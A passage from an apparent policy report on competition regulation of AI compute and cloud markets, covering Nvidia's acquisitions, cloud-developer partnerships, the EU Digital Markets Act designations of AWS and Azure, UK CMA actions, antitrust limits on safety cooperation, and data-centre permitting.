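The Run:ai decision shows how the Commission tests such a theory. The Commission found that Nvidia was probably dominant in chips for data centres, and asked whether Nvidia could make those chips work badly with the software of Run:ai's competitors. It concluded that Nvidia had neither the technical ability nor the incentive, because widely used tools kept the products compatible, and Run:ai's competitors confirmed this. It also found that Run:ai was not important enough for rival chip makers to suffer if they lost access to it, since customers had good alternatives or could write their own software.

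Hugging Face is much harder to dismiss as unimportant. But anyone can copy the models it hosts to another website, if the licence permits, and its main library is open source, so a rival could host both. The authority would need to estimate how many developers would switch to the rival, which it could do by checking traffic figures and asking developers where else they publish.

Nvidia's incentive to favour its own chips is easier to see. Suppose that doing so drove customers away and Hugging Face lost a third of its revenue, $50 million a year. If Nvidia earned a profit of $20,000 on each chip, it would need to sell only 2,500 more to make up the loss, and it sells millions a year. But the largest chip buyers employ their own engineers and are unlikely to choose hardware because of a website's default setting, so most of the extra sales would have to come from smaller companies.

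Nvidia also has a reason to keep the platform attractive to everyone, because it could lose much of what it paid for if developers stopped trusting the site. According to Fortune (2026), Nvidia sees open-weight models as a future source of revenue because OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are developing their own chips. This incentive is more likely to prevent obvious discrimination than subtle discrimination. Hardly any developers would be likely to leave if a library supported a rival's chip a few months late.

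In 2025 Hugging Face turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia, reportedly because it did not want a single dominant investor. The authority could ask for the board papers from that decision and from the sale a year later to see what the directors thought Nvidia's influence would do to the platform.

Nvidia has promised that users will not need its chips, that the platform will support every model builder, and that developers can keep using other chips and clouds. The promise does not cover ranking, the timing of support for new chips or access to rivals' information. MLex expects the pledge to become the central issue in the reviews (*Nvidia's Hugging Face openness pledge identifies US, EU antitrust fault line*). When Nvidia was planning its earlier acquisition of Run:ai, the advocacy group Open Markets Institute warned the European Commission not to rely on Nvidia's assurance that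 Run:ai's services would remain open source (*Open Markets Urges European Commission to Investigate Nvidia's Planned Acquisition of Run:ai*).

An authority could make the promise a binding condition, but would have to word it more precisely. The Next Web (2026) suggests a good measure: whether models and tools for competing chips remain as easy to publish and find as they are now. Before the deal closed, an authority could record how often such models appeared in search results and how soon the library supported each new chip. Nvidia would then have to match those figures, keep rivals' information away from its chip business and pay for an independent monitor. Engineers could still find ways around these conditions, and the authority would have to supervise compliance for years.

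Blocking the purchase would avoid that work. Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm collapsed in 2022 after American and European authorities objected. But Nvidia's rivals depended on Arm's designs and could not legally copy them, whereas they can copy most of what Hugging Face distributes. The case for blocking this purchase therefore seems weaker, unless the Justice Department finds that developers would stay on Hugging Face however badly it treated rivals' chips.

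Reviewing purchases one at a time can also miss their combined effect. Nvidia got clearance to buy Run:ai in 2024 partly because customers had alternatives. In 2025 it bought SchedMD, which makes widely used open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers, and it has also discussed taking over Reflection AI, a developer of open models. Each purchase might be harmless alone, but together they could leave customers with few tools that Nvidia does not own. The Justice Department can consider this combined effect because its investigation covers several of the deals at once.

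### Licences that come with the staff

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion for a licence to the chip designs of Groq, a start-up that makes chips for running trained models. Groq's chief executive, its president and many of its key employees moved to Nvidia. The companies did not file the deal for review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia's acqui-hire of Groq*. Groq still exists and the licence is non-exclusive, so Groq can in principle sell the same technology to others.

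American companies have to notify regulators when they buy shares or assets. The FTC has generally treated an exclusive licence as an asset but a non-exclusive one as an ordinary contract, and employees do not count as assets. A company can therefore take a non-exclusive licence to another company's technology and hire the people who understand it, and neither transaction requires notification on its own.

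Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal argue that Nvidia acquired Groq "in all but name". They reason that a licence is worth less to other companies if the engineers who would improve the technology now work for Nvidia. *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA's $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026), from Warren's office, adds that OpenAI had reportedly been considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after the deal and OpenAI bought more chips from Nvidia. If the Justice Department confirmed that, it would have direct evidence that a customer had lost an alternative to Nvidia. Some customers have presumably gained, though, because Nvidia announced a processor with Groq's technology in March 2026.

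The Justice Department asked about Nvidia's deal with Groq soon after it became public and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Nvidia says the deal fosters innovation, rewards entrepreneurs and benefits consumers. PYMNTS's *US Justice Department Examines Nvidia's $17 Billion Groq Deal* (2026) reports that Groq had a $350 million funding round in August 2026, which Nvidia planned to join. The round shows that investors see some value in what remains of Groq, but a company that takes money from Nvidia may not compete with it very hard.

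The department might impose a penalty but is unlikely to try to reverse the deal. In early 2026 the maximum penalty for failing to notify was $53,088 a day, and about to rise with inflation, according to Foley's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment*. At that rate a full year would cost Nvidia about $19 million, or 0.1 per cent of the deal's price. The department can also challenge a deal that did not require notification, but by then the engineers will have moved, and a court would struggle to order them back.

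Other companies have used similar arrangements. A letter from Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal to the two agencies cites Google's $2.4 billion deal with the coding start-up Windsurf and Meta's $14.3 billion deal with Scale AI, which prepares training data.

Britain has found a way to review such deals. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the developer Inflection AI and licensed its technology. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that this counted as a merger because the team and its know-how together formed a business. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. Seven EU countries had asked the Commission to examine it too, but they withdrew their requests after the Illumina ruling. The CMA's approach seems right, because competition depends on whether a rival still has the team and technology, and an authority can find that out even if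 the companies never signed a merger agreement.

### Minority stakes and cloud credits

A cloud company can also gain influence over a developer by investing in it. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, the FTC can order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of an offence. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic. FTC staff used the answers and documents to study Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The FTC (2025) published the staff's report on 17 January 2025.

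Staff found that the cloud companies received shares in the developers or a claim on their future revenue. In some cases they also received rights to be consulted, to control certain decisions or to limit the developer's dealings with others. The developers got capital and discounted computing, but had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. The cloud companies also gained access to some of the developers' technology and confidential business information.

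Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer, which must spend $3 billion of it on that company's cloud. If providing the service costs $1.5 billion, the cloud company has paid a net $2.5 billion for a stake worth $4 billion, and it can report $3 billion in sales to its own investors. The developer gets compute it might not have been able to obtain elsewhere. But it cannot move the $3 billion if another cloud offers the same chips for 20 per cent less, so the cheaper cloud loses a customer it would have won.

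FTC staff said the partnerships could do harm by reducing other developers' access to compute and skilled engineers, making it harder for the partnered developers to switch clouds, and giving the cloud companies information that their competitors lack. The study is strong evidence of what the contracts contained, because the companies were required to answer the FTC's questions, but much weaker evidence of harm, since it covered three partnerships and did not measure what happened to prices or to developers without a partner.

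The case for these deals is that few investors besides the cloud companies can supply the billions of dollars and the large number of chips that training requires. Without them, OpenAI and Anthropic might have sold themselves to a cloud company or fallen behind. The terms can also loosen as a developer grows. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in January 2025. Anthropic took money from both Amazon and Google, and by 2026 it was renting a whole data centre from SpaceX.

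OpenAI and Anthropic could bargain because every cloud company wanted them as customers. A developer with thirty employees lacks that power and may give up a future choice of cloud provider to get the chips it needs this year. An authority should probably worry more about long minimum-spending commitments, vetoes over work with competitors and access to confidential plans than about the investment itself. It could restrict those terms and still allow the investment.

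The OECD notes that authorities have to choose whether to treat partnerships as mergers or as agreements that might restrict competition. Merger law lets them act in advance, but only if one party gains some degree of control over the other. The rules on agreements can be applied to a single harmful clause, but usually only after the parties have signed and someone has shown the clause's effects.

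Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI shows how much depends on the first step of a merger review. Three authorities considered it, and none got as far as deciding whether it harmed competition:

- Germany's competition authority concluded in November 2023 that it could not review the partnership, because OpenAI had had too little business in Germany when Microsoft gained its influence.
- The European Commission found in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, as EU merger law requires. It then asked for more information about exclusivity clauses under the rules on agreements.
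- The CMA decided in March 2025 that it had no jurisdiction. British law has a lower standard, "material influence", which the CMA believed Microsoft had held since 2019.

The CMA would have needed to find that Microsoft's influence had since grown into control. It considered this for about 15 months and concluded that it had not. During that time, Microsoft gave OpenAI more freedom to get compute elsewhere. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. An authority that waits until a partnership becomes important may find that the relevant change happened years earlier, when the developer was too small to attract attention.

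### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI's restructuring in 2025 raised the question of who should control a developer when nobody is buying it, which competition law hardly addresses. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, incorporated in Delaware and based in California. The charity later set up a company to raise money from investors but kept control of it. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a plan that would have ended the charity's control and turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests.

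In the United States, state attorneys general protect charitable assets on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general could sue if the directors betrayed the charity's purpose, and California's could act to protect charitable assets held in that state. Both could therefore ask whether the charity was giving up something valuable, including its control, for too little, without having to define a market or show any effect on competition.

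In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. On 28 October the attorneys general said they would not oppose the revised plan. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company and Microsoft about 27 per cent, but special voting rights gave the foundation more power than its stake would suggest. The main conditions were:

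- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own standards for release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

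The attorneys general did well on the four tests of accountability. They saw confidential plans, demanded reasons and changed the outcome before it took effect, and they can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments. They also obtained the power to halt releases, which neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act gives to anyone.

However, the power to halt a release belongs to a committee inside OpenAI, and most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The agreement required only two directors, including the committee's chair, to serve on the foundation's board alone, and gave OpenAI a year to arrange this. A state lawyer can check that the committee exists and has the promised powers, but would find it much harder to judge whether it should have stopped a particular model. The attorneys general had this influence only because OpenAI began as a charity. Anthropic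 and xAI began as businesses, so neither state could use charity law to decide who controls them.

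## Setting rules for dominant cloud and software providers

A merger review covers a single deal, but a cloud company can treat its customers badly without buying another company. A competition authority can respond by suing over past conduct or by designating the company, which means formally finding it powerful enough for standing rules to apply to it. The United States mostly sues. The EU and Britain also bring cases, but both now have laws that let them designate companies.

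### Suing afterwards or setting rules in advance

In a lawsuit, the authority has to define a market, show that the company dominates it and prove that particular conduct harmed competition. If three equally large cloud companies all refused a developer's request for chips, the developer might lose because it could not show that any one of them dominated the market. If the authority wins, the remedy covers only the conduct it proved, and the company can often achieve the same result by other means.

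When an authority designates a company, it has to prove the company's market position only once. After that, a cloud company that charges departing customers a heavy penalty breaks a rule, whether or not anyone can show that the penalty affects competition. But a general rule can also forbid something harmless. For example, customers may like a discount for buying storage and AI models together, and the company has less chance to argue this under a general rule.

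AI makes it harder to choose between setting rules in advance and acting after harm occurs. Chips go out of date in a year or two, so a late remedy does little good, which favours rules in advance. But the market changes so quickly that a rule written this year may target the wrong practice by next year.

### How the EU designated Amazon and Microsoft

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies to "gatekeepers", companies that have a significant impact on the EU market, run a service that businesses need to reach their users, and hold an entrenched and durable position. The Act's list of services has included cloud computing from the start, along with search engines, social networks and operating systems.

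The European Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has either annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion for three years or a market value of at least €75 billion, and offers the same service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

Amazon and Microsoft easily meet the financial threshold, but their cloud services did not meet the thresholds for users. Kirkwood (2026) explains in *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* that individual users are hard to count because cloud companies mostly sell to other companies under contract. For example, if six million people use a bank's app that runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), they would all notice if AWS failed, but Amazon would count only the bank as a customer.

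The Act lets the Commission designate such a company anyway after a market investigation. It can consider the company's size, its advantages from data and scale, customers' switching costs, and whether the company works in several layers of the industry. On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Microsoft's Azure, with help from the Dutch competition authority. It questioned customers, competing cloud companies and software makers.

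In preliminary findings from June 2026, the European Commission said that AI tools and partnerships had become a decisive factor in customers' choice of cloud (*Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It also said that AWS and Azure appeared to keep much of the new demand that AI created. A hospital that chooses a cloud because it offers a certain model will probably store its scans there too, and then has more to move if it wants to leave.

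The European Commission made its final decision on 8 December 2026. *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* lists the main findings: Amazon and Microsoft are the EU's largest cloud providers, they have led the market for nearly two decades, and their proprietary technology makes it difficult for businesses to leave. The announcement gives no figures for how many customers switch providers or what switching costs them. Amazon said that the decision was wrong on the facts and the law and that it would appeal, so the evidence on switching will probably matter in court.

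Microsoft objected that the Commission had ignored Google, according to Foo (2026) in *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*. In the first quarter of 2026, AWS had 28 per cent of the world cloud market, Azure 21 per cent and Google Cloud 14 per cent. Those three shares alone contribute 1,421 points to the HHI, enough for a moderately concentrated market. When the investigations began, the Commission said its early evidence showed Google playing a less important role "for now", the news service Agence Europe reported.

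That answer works well for a retailer that needs to host a website, but less well for an AI developer, because Google owned twice as much AI compute as Amazon at the end of 2025. Half of Google's compute serves its cloud business, and that half alone would roughly match Amazon's total. The Commission must check at least once a year whether more companies qualify, so it could still add Google Cloud.

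### Which duties apply to cloud services

Amazon and Microsoft have until June 2027 to comply with the Act. Lawmakers wrote many of its duties with app stores, phones and search engines in mind, and some of the duties that would matter most to an AI developer do not clearly apply to cloud services.

| Duty in the Digital Markets Act | Does it apply to AWS and Azure? |
| --- | --- |
| Give customers free, continuous access to their data, and tools to move it | Yes |
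| Let users switch between software and services reached through the platform | Yes |
| Keep conditions for ending a contract proportionate | Yes |
| Make no use of customers' non-public data to compete with them | Yes |
| Do not make customers sign up for another listed platform service | Yes, but AI models are not a listed service |
| Let other companies' products work with the same features as the gatekeeper's own | Unclear, because the duty centres on operating systems and virtual assistants |
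| Do not favour one's own products in rankings | Probably not, because the definition of ranking omits cloud services |
| Offer fair and non-discriminatory general terms of access | No, only to app stores, search engines and social networks |

The ban on using customers' data could matter a great deal to developers, because a cloud company can see how many chips a developer rents, when a large training run starts and how fast the use of its model is growing. If the cloud company also sells models, it could use this information to time its own launch or approach the developer's customers. *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a Commission official confirmed that the companies may not use information from services hosted on their clouds in this way.

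However, nothing in the table requires Amazon or Microsoft to rent chips to a developer. The designation makes it easier for a developer to leave a cloud provider, but the developer still needs another provider with spare capacity.

Each company must report to the Commission on how it complies and publish a summary. The Commission can demand data, algorithms and explanations of them. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, or up to 20 per cent for repeated breaches, according to *欧盟将两美企列为首批云计算服务“守门人”企业* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026). If it finds a company in breach three times within eight years, it can open an inquiry that may end in an order to sell part of the business or a temporary ban on acquisitions.

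The Commission's fines have so far been well below those limits. In April 2025 it fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Act, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Apple's fine was less than 0.2 per cent of its annual turnover. On the four tests of accountability, the Act gives the Commission strong powers to see what companies are doing and to demand reasons, but the Commission has made only light use of its power to impose costs.

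The Commission doubts whether the duties suit cloud services. Alongside the two investigations, it opened an inquiry into that question, which was still running when it designated the companies. The European Commission's *Roundtables* (2026) lists the topics the Commission discussed with experts in July: technical compatibility between clouds, and the financial and other terms of cloud contracts. The final report is due by May 2027, about a month before Amazon and Microsoft have to comply.

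That report could lead to changes in the table. The Commission can extend a duty from one listed service to another through a delegated act, which does not need a full new law. For instance, it could make cloud services subject to the duty of fair access. One ground for doing so is that a gatekeeper's practice "prevents other operators from having the same access to a key input". AI chips fit the description of a key input well. Adding AI models to the list of services would require new legislation. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 wants the EU to add AI-related services, Tech Policy Press reported.

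A second EU law, the Data Act, already requires cloud companies of every size to help customers switch providers. From January 2027 it also bans switching fees. GeekRadar's *The EU names AWS and Azure cloud gatekeepers* (2026) points out that the fee is only one part of switching, and that moving the application is still the hard part.

### Britain designates Microsoft's software before its cloud

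Under a 2024 British law, the CMA can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. The law sets turnover thresholds but no minimum number of users, so the CMA does not have the Commission's problem of counting users.

In Britain, the CMA writes rules for each designated company instead of applying a fixed list of duties. It has to consult on the rules and show that they are proportionate. A company can defend a breach by proving that its conduct benefits users more than it harms competition. British rules should fit each company better than European ones, but the company can contest them at more points.

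In July 2025, the CMA finished a long investigation of the cloud market and concluded that competition was not working well (DCD, *"Competition is not working well," says UK CMA concluding cloud market investigation*). AWS and Microsoft each had between 30 and 40 per cent of British spending on cloud infrastructure, and fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched each year. The CMA found obstacles to switching, including data transfer fees and technical differences between clouds, although a low switching rate can also mean that customers are satisfied. It also found that Microsoft's licence terms made Microsoft software more expensive to run on competing clouds.

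The investigators recommended that the CMA consider strategic market status for both companies' cloud services. The CMA had not done so by November 2025, and in 2026 it investigated Microsoft's business software instead. On 16 October it proposed to designate Microsoft for that software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

It makes sense to start with the software because its price can affect which cloud a customer chooses. Suppose a company pays £100 to run Microsoft's database software on Azure and £150 to run it on Google's cloud. Google would have to charge £50 less for computing to win the customer, however good its machines were. Rules on the price of the software would remove that disadvantage without regulating the cloud itself.

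*The £1,100 lock-in* (Adshead, 2026) reports that AI was among the main issues in the responses to the investigation. Microsoft sells an AI assistant, Copilot, that works inside its office programs. A competing assistant is much less useful if it cannot read the same emails and documents, or if the customer has already paid for Copilot as part of a package. The CMA could require Microsoft to give other assistants the same access, but designation alone would not impose that requirement. Microsoft could also argue that some access is unsafe, since an assistant with access to a company's email can leak it.

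When the CMA designated Google as having strategic market status in search in autumn 2025, it included the AI summaries that appear with search results but left out the Gemini assistant. People increasingly put the same questions to both, so the CMA will probably have to change what the designation covers.

### What the Google search case did about AI

The United States has no equivalent law, so the government has to go to court. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search, mainly by paying phone makers and browser companies to make its search engine the default. Those payments came to more than $26 billion in 2021.

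Generative AI hardly came up in the US search antitrust trial against Google, but it was central to the remedy hearings in spring 2025. In his decision that September, Judge Amit Mehta wrote that it had changed the course of the case. His ban on exclusive distribution deals covers the Gemini app as well as search, because Google could have used the same kind of contract to promote its chatbot. Google must also share parts of its search index and some data on users' searches with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies.

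AI also made Mehta more cautious. Investors were putting huge sums into companies such as OpenAI, which seemed better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for years. Partly for that reason, Mehta refused to order Google to sell its Chrome browser, and he let it keep paying for default placement as long as the deals are not exclusive. The Justice Department had already dropped a demand that Google sell its stakes in AI companies, including Anthropic. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government then appealed too.

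The remedy should help a developer that wants phone makers to install its assistant, or one that needs fresh search results for its model's answers, but it does nothing for a developer that needs chips, because the case was about search. To deal with cloud computing, the government would have to bring a new case and prove a monopoly in that market. Mehta's caution also shows a weakness of suing in a fast-moving industry. By the time the case reached the remedy, he had to predict a market that the trial had barely examined.

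### Four remedies for a developer that rents chips

Suppose a developer rents 10,000 chips for three months at $2 an hour each, which costs about $43 million. It stores 10 petabytes of training data and saved models on the same cloud, and it wants the option of moving to another provider.

**Portability** would let the developer take its data to another provider. At 5 cents a gigabyte, the fee for moving 10 petabytes is $500,000, a little over 1 per cent of the rent. The transfer takes about nine days over a connection of 100 gigabits a second. Abolishing the fee would help, but it would rarely decide whether the developer moves. A long spending commitment, like those in the cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic, matters more because it ties the developer to its provider even if moving the data is free.

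A cloud company could evade the rule by exporting data slowly, or in a format that only its own tools read well. It could also drop the fee but withdraw discounts from customers who start to leave. An inspector can test the speed and format by exporting a sample and timing it. To check for withdrawn discounts, the inspector needs to compare the contracts of customers who left with those of similar customers who stayed. The Digital Markets Act forbids gatekeepers from giving worse service to customers who use their rights. A developer whose chip orders began to arrive late after it asked for an export would therefore have grounds to complain.

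**Interoperability** means that products from different companies work together. It would allow the developer to run the same software on several clouds, or to keep its data on one and rent chips from another. Today it may have to rewrite part of its code. If that takes twenty engineers three months at $40,000 a month each, the cost is $2.4 million, nearly five times the transfer fee, and the developer loses three months. No rule can remove all of this cost, since Google's and Amazon's chips differ from Nvidia's. But a rule could cover storage, networking and the tools for scheduling work, where the differences are more often the providers' choice.

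According to Faisal, Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, has said that cloud companies may face interoperability requirements in future. The usual way to evade such requirements would be to publish an interface that works but is slower than the one the company's own engineers use. A regulator could detect this by running the same job through both and comparing the speed.

**Equal access to compute** would help most in a shortage, but it is the hardest rule to write. Requiring equal prices would mean little, because whatever a cloud company's own laboratory pays stays within the company. A better rule would require that outside developers wait no longer for new chips than the company's own laboratory does for an order of similar size and duration.

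The company could satisfy that rule and still favour itself. If 100,000 new chips arrive and it puts 80,000 in a private cluster before the queue begins, it can share out the other 20,000 with perfect fairness. The overseer would have to count chips from the day of delivery and ask for a reason whenever the company moves some out of the rental business. Requiring a company to share its newest chips with competitors also gives it less reason to buy them early, and slower buying hurts everyone during a shortage.

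**Separation** of the cloud business from the AI laboratory would remove the provider's reason to discriminate between developers. In the mildest form, the two businesses keep separate accounts so that a regulator can see what passes between them. In a stricter form, they have separate managers and may not share customers' information. In the strictest form, the company must sell one of the two businesses. A cloud company without its own models would have no reason to favor one developer over another, unless one paid more.

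But a contract can restore much of what separation removes. Microsoft and OpenAI were always separate companies, yet Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025. A newly sold laboratory could immediately sign a ten-year deal for most of its former parent's chips. Exclusive or very long contracts between the two companies would be the clearest sign of evasion, followed by shared directors and staff who move back and forth. Separation could also weaken a strong competitor. Google designs its chips and models together, which is one reason it can compete with Nvidia.

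A queue rule and a limit on long spending commitments would probably help this developer more than free data transfer would. The European duties that clearly apply cover data transfer and the terms for ending a contract, but not the queue.

### The case for fewer rules

Some economists think that competition in AI is too strong to justify broad rules. Zach Meyers and Marc Bourreau make this case for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank. Amazon, Microsoft, and the French and Belgian telecoms regulators supported the work, though CERRE says they are not responsible for its contents.

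In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) distinguish static analysis of a market, which looks at current market shares and profits, from dynamic analysis, which looks at investment, new ideas and uncertainty about which business will win. They find that AI developers compete hard by both measures. Many firms make models, investors fund newcomers, and a developer can start from an open model instead of paying to train one from scratch. Meyers and Bourreau also think cloud companies have so far helped small developers more than constrained them.

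In their follow-up, *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, Meyers and Bourreau (2025) note that the problems authorities have identified concern what might happen, not past conduct. They therefore recommend narrow rules that let an authority weigh a practice's good effects against its bad ones. They support the Data Act's ban on transfer fees, close scrutiny of exclusivity clauses, and an industry scheme that would let people move their chat history between AI services. They doubt that the Digital Markets Act is the right tool against companies that favour their own products, because the same conduct can help customers discover a new service or give a risky product enough users to survive.

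The OECD's later figures on new developers and falling prices support Meyers and Bourreau's more reassuring view of models. Their findings on compute are less reassuring. They report that the largest cloud companies seem to win an even higher share of AI developers' business than of ordinary cloud business. They expected smaller cloud companies to have room to grow, and some have grown quickly, but the five largest American owners' share of the world's AI compute still rose through 2025.

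They also concede that authorities have waited too long before in digital markets that then settled permanently on one or two companies. An authority can repeal a rule on contract terms if it turns out to be unnecessary, but a market that has lost its challengers may not recover. A forced sale is much harder to undo than a rule on contract terms. The argument for restraint is therefore strong against separation but weak against limits on exclusivity and termination penalties. Amazon's complaint that designation will deter investment in Europe also depends on the rule. A duty to share new chips could plausibly have that effect, but a duty to let customers leave probably would not.

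### When competition law stands in the way of safety

The laws that stop dominant companies from excluding rivals also stop rivals from cooperating too closely, and some AI companies say this hinders safety work. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). If the companies had agreed to hold back their models, subscribers who pay for better ones would lose out.

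The subscribers will have to show an actual agreement. In *Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need facts that suggest one, and that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Executives who make similar speeches may hold similar opinions. The companies also kept releasing new models rapidly, which makes it hard to argue that they had agreed to slow down.

An agreement among developers to slow down would carry much more legal risk. In 1978 the US Supreme Court heard the case of an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids led to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether that was true, because competition law is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise. Developers that agreed to delay a dangerous model could expect a court to reject their safety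 argument for the same reason.

Most safety work is far from that line. Two companies that exchange methods for testing a model, or warn each other about a break-in, are not limiting what they sell. The danger grows as they move towards discussing release dates, how capable a model may be, or how much compute each company may use. But an agreement on these same subjects might reduce the pressure to race.

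Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would protect safety talks from antitrust claims. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work does not need to wait for one. Both can be right if they mean different work, since companies can share test results now but would need legal protection to agree on a joint limit on training.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reports in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption from antitrust law but welcomed guidance from regulators. The argument against an exemption is that the few companies it would cover already hold a large share of the market. In the name of safety, they could agree to delay cheap models or to refuse to work with developers of open-weight models, and customers would have no remedy.

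The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but its letter does not bind private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who are suing, and they can claim three times their losses. In 2015, Congress closed this gap for a narrow subject when it protected companies that share information about cyber threats. A similar law for AI could list the permitted topics, exclude prices and release dates, and require the companies to give the Justice Department a record of each meeting.

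Such a law would still not let the companies agree on a pause. Legislators who want to limit training or release can set the limit themselves, and companies that obey it will not have made an agreement with one another.

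## Permits, electricity and the protection of essential services

A competition authority can tell a cloud company how to treat its customers. Local councils, electricity regulators and financial supervisors also have practical power over AI, because the company needs land, water and electricity to run its chips, and usually borrowed money as well. Councils and electricity regulators can use their power before a data centre is built, when a refusal disrupts far fewer people than a closure would later.

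### Who lets a data centre connect

In the United States, a city or county normally decides whether a company may build a data centre on a given site. State agencies issue permits for the exhaust from backup generators and often for water use, and a state commission oversees the terms on which utilities supply power. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates transmission between states, but it has little authority over the main Texas grid, which lies within the state. In England, the local council usually decides whether to approve the building, though ministers can take over important applications. Ofgem regulates the companies that own the wires.

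A state can attach conditions to grid connections. Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, does this for new sites that request 75 megawatts or more. The state's Public Utility Commission sets the detailed standards.

| Condition | What the large user must do | Problem it addresses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure | Report similar requests elsewhere in Texas that could lead it to drop this one, and describe its backup generators | Companies apply in several places and build in one |
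| Payment | Pay at least $100,000 for the first study, show a financial commitment and contribute to the cost of connection | Other customers could end up paying for lines that nobody uses |
| Curtailment | Cut its demand or run its backup generators when the grid operator orders it in an emergency | Households could lose power while data centres keep running |

Disclosing duplicate applications matters because a company that wants one 500-megawatt site may apply in five places, and planners who don't know this will prepare for 2,500 megawatts. If a utility with a million other customers then builds a $300 million line to a site the company abandons, each of those customers could pay $300 for it.

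Curtailment harms some users much more than others. A developer can save a half-trained model and resume the next day, but a hospital may need an answer about a scan immediately. The grid operator orders a cut in megawatts, and the data centre's owner decides whose work stops. A cloud company could keep its own models running and switch off a rival that rents chips in the same building. A regulator could prevent this by requiring the owner to publish the order in which it cuts customers off, but the Texas law has no such rule.

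### The proposed pause in Virginia

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and some of its legislators want to stop more from being built. Senator Russet Perry, who represents part of that cluster, has introduced Senate Bill 843, which would impose a three-year moratorium. From 1 July 2027, local governments could not approve any rezoning, special-use permit, site plan or plan of development for a data centre (Scott, *State senator calls for data center moratorium in Virginia*, 2026). The bill would also block state permits and related energy infrastructure (Krishnan, *Virginia Democratic Senator Proposes Statewide 3-Year Data Center Moratorium*, 2026). The state would use the time to plan for the effects on the grid and on customers' bills (Potomac Local News, *Perry proposes statewide data center moratorium bill*, 2026). It is one of several such bills awaiting the legislative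 session in January.

Governor Abigail Spanberger prefers a milder plan. Where local zoning already permits data centres, a company can sometimes build one without a separate decision by elected officials. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom* that Spanberger would end this automatic approval for any data centre that uses more than 25 megawatts. Companies could still build, but residents could attend a public hearing and perhaps challenge the decision.

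A moratorium would give the state time to plan, but it could also increase concentration. Companies that already have data centres in Virginia would keep them, and a newcomer would have to rent from them or build elsewhere. The owners could also get more compute from the same electricity by replacing old chips. At the power ratios used earlier to check chip counts, moving from H100s to GB200s gives nearly 80 per cent more. A legislature worried about both the grid and concentration could instead limit new connections and reserve some of them for companies without a large site in the state.

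### What a permit cannot control

A permit applies to a building, and the authority that grants it usually has no say over who uses the chips inside or for what. When SpaceX agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic, a different developer gained control of what the chips were used for, but the building and its power demand could stay the same.

American law also limits what officials can ask for in return for a permit. In *Nollan* (1987) and *Dolan* (1994), the Supreme Court held that when officials demand property as a condition of building, the demand must relate to the harm the building would cause and be roughly proportionate to it. A county can therefore make a data centre pay for the substation it needs. The county would struggle to defend requiring the owner to give a tenth of its chips to universities, because the data centre does not cause the universities' shortage of computers.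 Utilities generally have to serve similar customers on similar terms, so they could not refuse power to a developer because they thought its model was dangerous.

Size thresholds also leave gaps. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^25 FLOP in a month and needs about 18 megawatts, if cooling and losses add a fifth to the equipment's power use. That is below both the Texas threshold and Spanberger's. These thresholds make sense for protecting a grid, but a government that used them to find powerful models would miss some.

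### When many banks depend on one cloud

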